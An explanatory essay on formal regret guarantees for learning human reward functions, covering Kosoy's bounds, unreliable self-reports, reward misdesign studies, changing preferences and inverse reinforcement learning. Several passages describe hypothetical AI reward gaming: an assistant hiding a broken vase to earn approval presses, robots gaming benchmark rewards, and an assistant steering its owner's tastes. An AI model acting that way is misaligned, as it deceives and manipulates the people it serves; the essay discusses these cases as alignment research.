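# Formal guarantees about human reward functions that people do not clearly understand

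## What a guarantee about a reward function says

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how a program can find out what a person wants and act on it. Most methods represent the person's wants as a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number, so that a higher total means better by the person's values. Few people could write down their own reward function, so a program has to estimate it from what they say and do. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that such a program will do well if certain assumptions hold. Some of those assumptions are about the person, who may be unable to confirm them.

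A household assistant program that runs the appliances, orders the groceries and tidies up has to learn how the owner wants the home run. The owner is the teacher, the person whose values the program has to learn and who provides demonstrations, answers, comparisons or corrections for it to learn from. The learner is the algorithm that infers the reward function from this material and acts on it. It follows a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation, such as leaving papers on the hall table alone, starting the dishwasher after ten, or turning the heating down when the last person goes to bed.

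Suppose the owner's true reward function scores each day between 0 and 1. The best possible policy in that house averages 0.9 a day, and the assistant's policy averages 0.7. The shortfall of 0.2 a day, or 73 points over a year, is the assistant's regret. A leaking roof that no policy could fix adds nothing to the regret, because the comparison is with the best available policy. Nobody can measure the regret directly, because nobody has written down the owner's true reward function. A proof is attractive because it can still put an upper limit on the regret.

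Having the assistant copy its owner would be simpler, but the assistant would then load the dishwasher as badly as the owner does. Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that copying depends on what people already know how to do. A chess program built from the games of strong players can be strong, and may even become slightly better than those players by combining the best play of many people. But a program that invents new strategies and plays far better than human players needs something like reward maximisation.

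### The form of a regret bound

The guarantees that learning theorists prove mostly have the same shape: if these assumptions hold, then regret is at most this much. A theorem that Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, published in 2019 has all the parts on view. In the setting of Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the world is a finite set of states. The learner picks one of finitely many actions in each state, chance settles which state comes next, and the reward function R gives every state a number from 0 to 1. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, through a discount factor γ just below 1. A history of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on then has the value

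(1 − γ) × [R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …]

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.999 corresponds to looking roughly 1,000 steps ahead. Regret is the expected value of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy.

Then come the assumptions. The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a description of how the world responds to actions with a description of how a human advisor behaves, and the learner may hand single decisions to that advisor. Under every hypothesis the advisor never steps into a trap (an action that causes a large loss which nobody can undo) and takes a best long-run action with probability greater than ε in every state. If all this is so and γ is close enough to 1, there is a policy whose regret, whichever hypothesis is the true one, stays below

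C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here A is the number of actions, t measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant.

The last factor shrinks as the horizon grows, so regret tends to zero. Its exponent means that halving the bound takes a horizon sixteen times as long. A less skilful advisor raises the bound surprisingly little, because ε appears under a fourth root. A longer list of hypotheses raises it a good deal more, and going from ten to twenty roughly triples it.

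The theorem guarantees that a constant C exists but does not give its value, which makes it less helpful to someone responsible for an actual house, who would want a number. To give a sense of scale, if C were 1, with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, the bound would drop below 1 only when the horizon passed about 460 million decisions, or some 875 years at one decision a minute. Regret on this scale can never exceed 1, so with any shorter horizon the bound rules nothing out. The algorithm may well do far better than its bound, but nobody has proved that it does. Theorems of this sort show that learning is possible under the assumptions and how its difficulty grows. Kosoy herself had described her results up to 2018 as coarse, and the models behind them as grossly over-simplified.

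This theorem is also limited as a guarantee about values, because its hypotheses all share one reward function. They differ in how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and the learner receives the rewards as it goes along. A guarantee about an unknown reward function also needs hypotheses with different reward functions.

### Why a proof moves the doubt to the assumptions

A guarantee needs assumptions whichever algorithm is used, as an example from Kosoy shows. In one world, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. If the learner cannot tell beforehand which world it is in, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them, whatever algorithm it uses.

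The same argument applies to two possible owners instead of two possible worlds. Someone offers to buy the owner's old piano, but only tonight. One owner would miss the piano every day if it were sold, and the other would miss the money every day if it were not. An assistant with no information about which owner it works for cannot have low regret with both. A guarantee of low regret therefore needs an assumption that either rules out one of the owners or connects the owner's behaviour to which one they are.

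A proof changes where one has to look for mistakes. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, writes that a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, though it does not bring absolute confidence. She thinks this is much better than a string of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. She gives an example from computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who picks a birthday as the password. The proof is still correct, but the user failed to meet one of its conditions. She adds that checking the conditions for an AI system may require knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

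Skalse similarly wants quantitative safety guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions other people can audit. These assumptions are harder to audit than a password, which an administrator can check against a date of birth. In value learning, the most important assumption is the behavioural model, the rule by which the teacher's reward function is supposed to produce the teacher's behaviour or answers. Skalse points out that no type of data shows a reward function directly, so every method has to assume some such rule. In practice that means assuming something about ethics and human psychology, and Skalse does not expect anyone to get it exactly right.

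### Three promises under one name

People use the word "guarantee" for promises that depend on the teacher in very different ways.

The owner may vouch for a written reward function. An engineer drafts one that, for example, adds points for a clean kitchen and subtracts them for noise after eleven, and the owner reads it and agrees that it is right. Theorems can then bound the assistant's regret as measured by that function. But people do misreport what they value, and if the owner has misjudged their own wishes, the assistant will pursue the wrong thing even though the theorems still hold.

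A theorem can instead guarantee success on the condition that the teacher behaves in a certain way, so nobody has to write the reward function down. In the setting of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay of Kosoy's, the learner starts out knowing neither the environment nor the reward function, and an advisor knows both. Kosoy proved that total regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(2/3). Average regret per step therefore falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), which is at most 0.1 after a thousand steps and 0.01 after a million, up to a constant factor. The proof requires the advisor to be more likely to take the optimal action than any other, which she later called a rather strong assumption. An owner who leaves the dishes in the sink four nights out of five, and is annoyed about it every morning, violates this assumption. The theorem then does not apply, and a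 learner that runs anyway may settle on a reward function that favours dirty dishes.

One can also prove a result for every reward function in a stated class, whatever the teacher says or does. Suppose an assistant's owner wants loose papers either filed or left where they are, and nobody knows which. If the owner likes filing, a day with filed papers scores 1 and a day with untouched papers scores 0.8. If the owner hates filing, untouched papers score 1 and filed papers 0.1. By leaving the papers alone, the assistant loses at most 0.2 a day in either case, and the proof does not depend on the owner's answers. It does depend on the owner having one of these two reward functions, so the bound no longer applies if the owner in fact wants the papers thrown out as a fire hazard. Even when the bound holds, an assistant whose owner likes filing loses 0.2 every day that it leaves the papers alone.

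A guarantee for every member of a class is also stronger than a guarantee on average. Kosoy's 2019 proof first bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, then multiplies that bound by N to get one that holds for each hypothesis. This works because regret is never negative. If ten regrets average at most 0.02, they add up to at most 0.2, so none can exceed 0.2. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she explains that the average alone is not enough because an algorithm can do well across a large collection of possible universes, but people live in only one. Similarly, an assistant that suits most households can still serve an owner with unusual tastes badly.

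Theorems often combine these promises. The 2019 bound holds for every hypothesis on its list, and each of those hypotheses includes a well-behaved advisor. So it helps to check exactly what varies and what stays fixed in any "for all" claim.

### Four channels from a person to an algorithm

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she set out in 2018, is the fullest early statement of the idea that regret bounds can show that a machine serves human values. An upper bound on regret guarantees performance. If the reward function in the bound is the one that people actually hold, the bound also guarantees alignment to some extent, meaning that the system pursues what people value. This guarantee is informative because the bound can cover a learner that has no direct access to the true function and must learn about it through a teacher. It would be trivial if the learner were simply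 given the function. Proving alignment then becomes a matter of proving the right regret bounds. The programme is still running. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group CORAL, Kosoy says that one of its purposes is to prove that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

The 2018 programme listed four channels through which values could reach an algorithm.

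In formal communication, both sides fix the meaning of messages in advance. The person might write out the whole utility function, produce a reward signal by hand, or give verdicts on hypothetical situations. Kosoy thought human values were too complicated to describe precisely without great difficulty. A hand-made signal is more realistic, but to capture everything the person cares about, it would have to reflect events far outside the person's view. It also goes wrong if something corrupts the person or the connection between person and machine, and an algorithm that maximises the signal has an incentive to cause that corruption. For a distant goal, the signal may carry almost no information until someone has reached the goal. A satisfaction button in the owner's hallway would have all these defects. For example, the assistant could earn presses by hiding a broken vase, and the owner could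 not press the button in June for a garden that will look right in three years. Kosoy concluded that formal communication might be better suited to tasks of limited scope, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, than to learning human values in full.

With informal communication, the person uses natural language or some other medium whose meaning the learner has to work out. Kosoy raised no separate objection to this channel, but having to work out the meaning is itself a problem. If an owner asks for a "nice" living room, the request is of little use until the learner finds out what "nice" means in that house.

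With demonstration, the algorithm infers a person's values by watching them pursue those values. Kosoy points out that people can demonstrate a preference only as far as they can satisfy it. In her example, she is offered a chess game against Garry Kasparov in which she wins $100 if she beats him and pays $100 if she loses. She would decline because she would almost certainly lose. A machine that could beat Kasparov learns little from her refusal, since she would also refuse if she did not want more money or thought chess was intrinsically bad. This makes it hard to prove that a learner will pick up a person's preferences and then satisfy them much better than the person does, which is the main reason for wanting the learner. Kosoy relates the problem to the distinction in computer science between solving a problem and verifying a solution, which can be much easier. She suggests letting the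 machine offer advice and observe which advice the person takes, as one way around the problem.

Reverse engineering would derive a person's values from a complete formal description of that person, such as an uploaded brain. Kosoy did not think this very realistic, but she kept it on the list because it might help in thought experiments that test definitions of imperfect rationality.

A protocol can use several channels together. The choice of channels matters to anyone judging the guarantee because it determines what the guarantee must assume. A written specification requires people to be right about their own values, while demonstration requires them to act on those values reliably enough for the proof to hold, which many people may find harder.

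### Whether there is a function to learn

All four channels assume that the owner has a reward function to convey. The classic support for this assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must never run in a circle. If one lottery ranks between two others, the person must find some mixture of those two equally good. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, must not change which side the person prefers. If preferences meet these axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

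Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that people may not have access to their precise utility functions through introspection, but the theorem needs only comparisons between pairs of options. This makes it well suited to value learning. For example, suppose the owner's ideal evening has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the owner is indifferent between a quiet dinner for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the ideal evening and a 30% chance of the worst, the quiet dinner has utility 0.7, and the owner does not need to know that number.

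The theorem assumes consistent preferences, though, and does not show that any particular person has them. An owner who prefers a tidy house to a lively one, a lively house to a cheap one and a cheap house to a tidy one has no utility function, so asking more questions will not uncover one. Consistency would not guarantee an adequate reward function either. Skalse notes that several of the theorem's assumptions fail when an agent acts step by step over time, so a reward function that scores each state separately may not be able to express every reasonable preference. For example, an owner may want the children to take turns with the chores, and a score for today's state cannot capture this unless the state records whose turn came last.

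Kosoy finds the objection that humans have no utility function deeply unconvincing. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she suspects that much of the behavioural research behind it would not replicate. She puts more weight on the observation that people who learn about an irrational habit recognise it as irrational and change their behaviour, unless the habit is too minor to bother with. Irrationality would then be a product of limited computation or information, of errors that fade in the long run, or of noise, rather than a basic fact about what people want. She treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as evidence for utility functions, though not watertight proof, and finds stronger evidence in the success of theories that rely on them, such as control theory and game theory. In 2018 she compared human values to the centre of mass of the sun, which astrophysicists use even though nobody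 can define it perfectly without deciding which particles belong to the sun.

This argument is persuasive for mistakes that people disown as soon as they see them. It is weaker for the owner with the circular preferences, who may see the circle, agree that a preference has to be dropped, and not know which one. To act for that owner, the assistant needs a normative assumption about which of the owner's choices express values and which are errors. Observing the owner for longer cannot provide that assumption, because the same behaviour is consistent with different ways of dividing values from errors.

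## Writing the reward function down and vouching for it

When the owner vouches for a written reward function, the guarantee relies on the owner's word rather than on a theory of how the owner behaves. Its value therefore depends on how accurate a reward function is likely to be when its owner has vouched for it.

Suppose the written function never differs from the true one by more than δ on any day's score. It can then overstate the assistant's average by at most δ and understate the best policy's average by at most δ, so the true regret exceeds the regret measured with the written function by at most 2δ. If the measured regret is 0.05 a day and δ is 0.1, the owner loses at most 0.25 a day. But δ has to cover days the owner has never imagined. An assistant that maximises the written function will favour situations that the function overrates, which nobody may have considered when signing.

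### What people can report about themselves

People's direct answers about their values can be unreliable. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that people often answer by quick rules of thumb, and may lack the relevant knowledge or the ability to think through the consequences. Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer usually exists, which is the one the person would give after seeing their own biases, learning all the relevant facts and thinking for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for actual people. A person's signature on a written reward function records only what they think when they sign it, which may differ from what they would conclude after that reflection.

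Psychologists have measured some of these failings. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, covers experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. The result is relevant to reward functions because a reward function is largely a list of reasons with weights attached. An owner who writes "tidy hall, 3 points" is reporting a reason. However, the shoppers had nothing to care about, since the stockings did not differ. That people invented reasons for an arbitrary choice is only weak evidence that they are wrong about why they lock the medicine cabinet.

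A reward function also needs numbers, and the numbers people give depend on how they are asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In a typical pair from this line of research, one bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, while the other wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet, then name a higher selling price for the riskier bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found it in 1979 in experiments they had designed to eliminate it.

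These reversals create a practical problem for anyone who wants the owner to sign off on a reward function. If the owner puts a number on each outcome separately, the function may rank outcomes differently from the owner's own choices, and someone has to decide which method counts. The reversals do not show that people are confused about what matters most to them, because bets like these are unfamiliar and the stakes are small.

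Vouching differs from writing because the person reads something already on paper and confirms that it is theirs. Experiments on choice blindness come close to testing this. In the first, from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants objected at the time in only 13% of those trials.

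A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a value, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Participants caught 47% of the reversals, counting those they claimed only afterwards to have noticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

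People who had chosen the very end of the scale were better at noticing reversals, but they still missed 31% of them. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than others. Among politically active people, those who rated current issues noticed more reversals than those who rated principles, which suggests that having already thought about a question helps.

Later experiments found the same kind of failure at different rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of 264 altered answers. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the alterations, but 72% of participants missed at least one. People do not always detect more swaps when the choice concerns them closely. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents spotted 11.1% of swaps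 at the time if the choice was relevant to them and 9.5% if it was not.

Grassi and colleagues doubt that people fail to notice the swaps. They had 64 people choose between pictures while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened in manipulated trials whether or not the participant said anything, and participants often reported afterwards that they had noticed swaps they had not mentioned. They conclude that people detect the swap but hesitate to say so. They call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Only 11 participants in the first experiment had any swaps that they reported neither during the session nor afterwards, the choices had no moral content, and a wide pupil does not prove that the person could have said what was wrong. Still, the finding fits an earlier study from Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*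 (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), in which people were less confident about altered political answers even when they had not detected the alteration.

When an engineer asks an owner to sign off on a reward function, an error the owner notices but does not mention does as much damage as one the owner misses. The two problems call for different remedies. If owners are reluctant to object, the engineer can tell them that the draft contains deliberate mistakes and pay them for each one they find. The share of planted mistakes they catch also gives a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If owners cannot see the mistakes, payment will not help much, but the Argentine result suggests asking how confident they are about each line and reviewing the lines they are unsure of.

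### When the goal is known and the function is still wrong

Even an owner with perfect self-knowledge would have to write that knowledge down as a function. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this step on its own in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by telling participants exactly what the goal was. The 30 participants had training in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal was for it to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger (hungry or fed) and thirst (thirsty or not).

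Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) submitted four numbers that did not encode the task for every placement of food and water. One expert gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these numbers is to keep drinking and never eat, although they look sensible as ratings of how pleasant each condition is. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 on most steps. An agent that sets out for the food has only a 39% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty, and once thirsty it loses a point per step while it walks back to drink.

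Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts chose reward values by ranking how good each condition was, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. This is a serious problem for vouching because an owner could check and agree with every line of the function and still sign one that starves the agent.

An alternative is to watch what a learner does with the function, but that tests the function and the learner together. Of the 22 experts who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One expert discarded a function that scored about 138,000 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed,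 then changed how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. The new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). An owner who approves a reward function after it works well for a month with one assistant therefore has little reason to trust it with the next model.

Most of these experts were students, and they had one hour and worked in one toy world. More time would probably have helped. But they knew the true objective, which nobody knows in a real house.

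Published reward functions have similar defects. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on teaching software to drive and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could work out the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

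A second test covers risk. If a function ranks crashing below staying parked and staying parked below arriving, there is a probability p of arriving at which it treats driving and parking as equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. For example, suppose parking scores 0, arrival 10 and a crash −90. Then p is 0.9, so driving scores the same as parking on average when there is one crash for every nine completed trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published functions and compared the results with human accident rates. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving scores as well as parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

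The researchers who wrote these functions did not want such cars. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, and the others were for training in research, where a heavy crash penalty can teach a program never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that designers can keep the true reward function fixed and add a separate, temporary aid for training. Eight of the closely examined papers mixed in such aids, and none described them separately from the true reward function. All eight teams that explained how they arrived at their function had adjusted it until the program behaved acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still concludes that designers in driving research give this stage too little attention.

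Both tests are useful because the owner only has to compare outcomes, not assign numbers to them. An owner who doesn't know what a kitchen fire is worth in points can still say whether they would rather have the assistant switched off for a month or have it cook 29 good dinners and start one fire.

Some evidence suggests that people read reward functions better than they write them. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people, recruited online, videos of simple tasks such as a robot moving a suitcase, and asked them to fill in a table of scores that would produce the behaviour. 53% of the tables were wrong. The same people found it easier to state the goal, but 82% of their goals were wrong, often because they included intermediate steps, such as the robot holding the suitcase, that were no longer true at the end. In two follow-up studies with clearer videos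 or a simpler format, about a third of the score tables were wrong, and a similar share of the goals. A separate group of 15 read finished tables and picked which of three videos each would produce, and 91% of their answers were right. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their tasks involved no chance and only six or seven facts. Even so, it may be better to have an engineer write the function, ask the owner to predict what the assistant will do under it, and treat a wrong prediction as a reason not to sign.

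Language models now do some of the engineer's work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the result. Such functions typically beat human-written ones on benchmark scores. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking on the spot. Another policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

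This is a small study with only two raters, both authors, but hopping backwards is clearly a poor way to walk. The language models had searched for reward functions that led to high benchmark scores, but people had written the benchmark's own reward function, and somebody still had to vouch for it. The recordings were also a poor check. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had done its task matched the benchmark closely for simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly for care tasks (0.36), where success can depend on things a viewer cannot see, such as contact force.

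One can also measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's comparisons between sets of behaviours, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does. The paper warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe, so this method still relies on self-report.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the signed function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than taking it literally. If the owner wrote the function before getting a cat, the fact that it doesn't mention cats is weak evidence of how much the owner cares for this one, and the assistant should act cautiously around it. The results of Booth and colleagues support this reading, since 25 of the 30 experts wrote functions that worked when food and water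 were close together and only 14 wrote functions that also worked when they were far apart. But the method treats the signature as one more piece of behaviour to interpret, so it needs an assumption about how people come to write their reward functions.

### Which version of the owner signs

So far, the owner's true reward function has been fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the state of the world includes the person's current reward function, which the AI system's actions can change.

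For example, in January an assistant's owner scores an evening with friends at 0.9 and an evening of television at 0.5. Friends often cancel, so a policy of inviting them averages only 0.6. If the assistant keeps suggesting television, the owner's score for it could rise to 0.8 by summer. Under the January function, the television policy has a regret of 0.1 an evening. Under the summer function, it is better than inviting friends by 0.2. A correct bound can be proved for either function, but the proof doesn't determine which function the guarantee should use.

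If the assistant scores each evening by whatever function the owner has that evening, it can gain as much by changing the owner as by improving the evening, and changing the owner may be easier. Holding it to the January function removes this incentive, but then the assistant ignores changes the owner would welcome, such as a new love of opera or the arrival of a child. A stricter rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every function the owner might come to hold, but often little besides doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. They also found that a shorter planning horizon partly helps. An assistant that looks only one evening ahead has no reason to cultivate a taste for television, but it also neglects tasks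 whose benefits come later, such as planting the garden.

These results about formal models don't show how far a real assistant would shift its owner's tastes. Choice-blindness experiments give mixed evidence on how easily preferences change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can like a rejected option more within seconds of being told that they chose it. Swedish researchers reported that altering people's answers also shifted their voting intentions, but Rieznik and colleagues saw no such shift in Argentina. If the effect is real, even reading a mistaken draft aloud to the owner could nudge them towards it.

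Asking for a new signature every year only partly solves the problem, because the assistant has had a year to influence the person who signs. The owner could state in advance which kinds of influence are acceptable, for instance that the assistant may recommend a concert but may not hide invitations. This list would be much shorter than a full reward function.

### Signing for less

If people cannot vouch for a description of everything they want, perhaps they can vouch for a description of one small task. Kosoy's example was putting a strawberry on a plate. A one-line function gives 1 point if the strawberry is on the plate and 0 otherwise, and nobody will misread it. But it also gives 1 point if the strawberry is on the plate and the kitchen is flooded. Leaving something out of a reward function means treating it as if it does not matter, and a one-line function leaves out nearly everything.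 This may be harmless with a weak assistant, but a very capable one might find that it can raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% by locking the family out of the room.

A list of forbidden harms deals with this more directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification might require that no hob stays on in an empty house and that no outside door stays unlocked at night, without having to define a good evening.

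An owner can check such lines more easily than a table of weights, because the owner does not have to weigh a clean floor against a quiet evening. The study of rewards written by language models offers some indirect support, since its two raters agreed much more on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Some of these lines already exist. An international standard for robots that work next to people limits the contact force on parts of the body, and a proof that the robot stays within those limits would have ruled out the itch-scratching policy however much reward it earned.

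The main objection is that a list forbids only what is on it. An assistant forbidden to leave the hob on can still dry wet towels over a candle. The owner can instead permit only listed actions, which rules out unlisted harms but also many useful actions nobody thought to list. Another option is to penalise all large effects on the surroundings. Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty can have the same problems as other training aids, since it too replaces what people want with advice on how to behave.

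A second difficulty is that someone has to translate words like "harm" into states of the world model. Whether throwing away a box of old letters harms the owner depends on the owner's values, which the short list was meant to avoid. One can restrict the list to things that instruments measure, such as temperature and force, but then it will not protect the letters. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model, so it does not cover candles if the model leaves them out.

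The list cannot avoid trade-offs either. No assistant that cooks can reduce the chance of a fire to zero, so the specification has to state an acceptable probability, and the owner has to sign for that number. The driving researchers got the same judgement wrong by a factor of thousands. It is easier here in one respect, because other people can read the probability in the list and compare it with how often fires start in ordinary kitchens, whereas in a reward function it is hidden in the ratio between two weights.

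An assistant that does nothing will satisfy most such lists. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a fallback that is usually safe over the long term, though they note that a driver whose brakes have failed has to steer one way or the other. Similarly, if an assistant that runs the heating switches itself off during a frost, the pipes may burst. Even where inaction is safe, it leaves the owner without dinner. A signed list can limit harm, but it does not bound regret, because the assistant cannot learn from it which of the permitted dinners the owner would enjoy.

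## Choosing an assumption about how the teacher behaves

If the assistant can infer a reward function from what its owner does, nobody has to sign off on one. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their purchases.

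Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward function to act on. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a policy does. A policy for the owner's kitchen needs an entry for every arrangement of dirty dishes, while "likes clean plates at breakfast" covers most of them.

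How accurate the inferred reward function has to be depends on its use. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program meant only to imitate someone can work with a false account of that person's motives, as long as the imitation is good. An assistant that acts on its owner's behalf needs a true account, because it will also do things the owner has never done.

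The learner uses its behavioural model to infer a teacher's reward function from behaviour. For each possible reward function, it predicts the policy that a teacher with that function would follow, and it keeps the reward functions whose predicted policy matches what it observed.

Suppose an owner orders a takeaway on 73 evenings out of 100 and cooks on the other 27. Depending on the behavioural model, the owner's reward for a takeaway minus their reward for cooking can be 1, 0.5, 0 or −1.

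### Teachers who choose the best option, or nearly

The simplest assumption is that the teacher acts optimally. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. In each situation, an optimal teacher takes only actions with the highest Q. Ng and Russell assumed this in 2000. The assumption requires no guess about what kinds of mistakes people make, and if it is true, the teacher's behaviour already shows the learner an optimal policy.

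Assuming that the teacher is optimal gives strange results for real people, though. An optimal teacher who sometimes orders a takeaway and sometimes cooks must value the two equally, so the learner would infer a difference in value of 0, even if the teacher cooked on only one evening. If the owner had ordered a takeaway every night, the learner could conclude that takeaways are at least as good as cooking, but not how much better they are.

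Most algorithms that allow for mistakes assume a Boltzmann-rational teacher or something close to it. Such a teacher takes action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. With two options, A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

For the takeaways, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If β is 1, a takeaway is better than cooking by about 1. If β is 2, it is better by about 0.5, because an owner who makes fewer mistakes would pick takeaways this often even if the difference were smaller. If β is 0.1, it is better by about 10. All three combinations fit the 100 evenings equally well, so β has to come from somewhere else.

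This model has advantages over perfect optimality. One odd evening no longer overturns the inference, and how often the owner chooses something shows how strongly they prefer it. The model also makes mistakes rarer as more is at stake, which seems right for someone who often picks a mediocre restaurant but hardly ever leaves the gas on.

But the model treats the size of the loss as the only thing that makes a mistake more or less likely. Suppose an owner makes a serious mistake every year by forgetting to replace the smoke alarm battery. A learner using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the owner barely cares about the alarm. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, add that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every option exactly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model describes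 people of limited ability. A good fit to the data doesn't confirm the model either, since Skalse shows that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward function.

A close relative is the maximum-causal-entropy teacher, who maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × [R(t) + α × H(t)]

Here R(t) is the reward at step t, and H(t) is the entropy of the teacher's choice at that step, which is higher the more evenly the teacher spreads probability over the options. The number α sets how much weight the entropy gets. Skalse motivates the model with the example of a train journey. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would cause a long delay.

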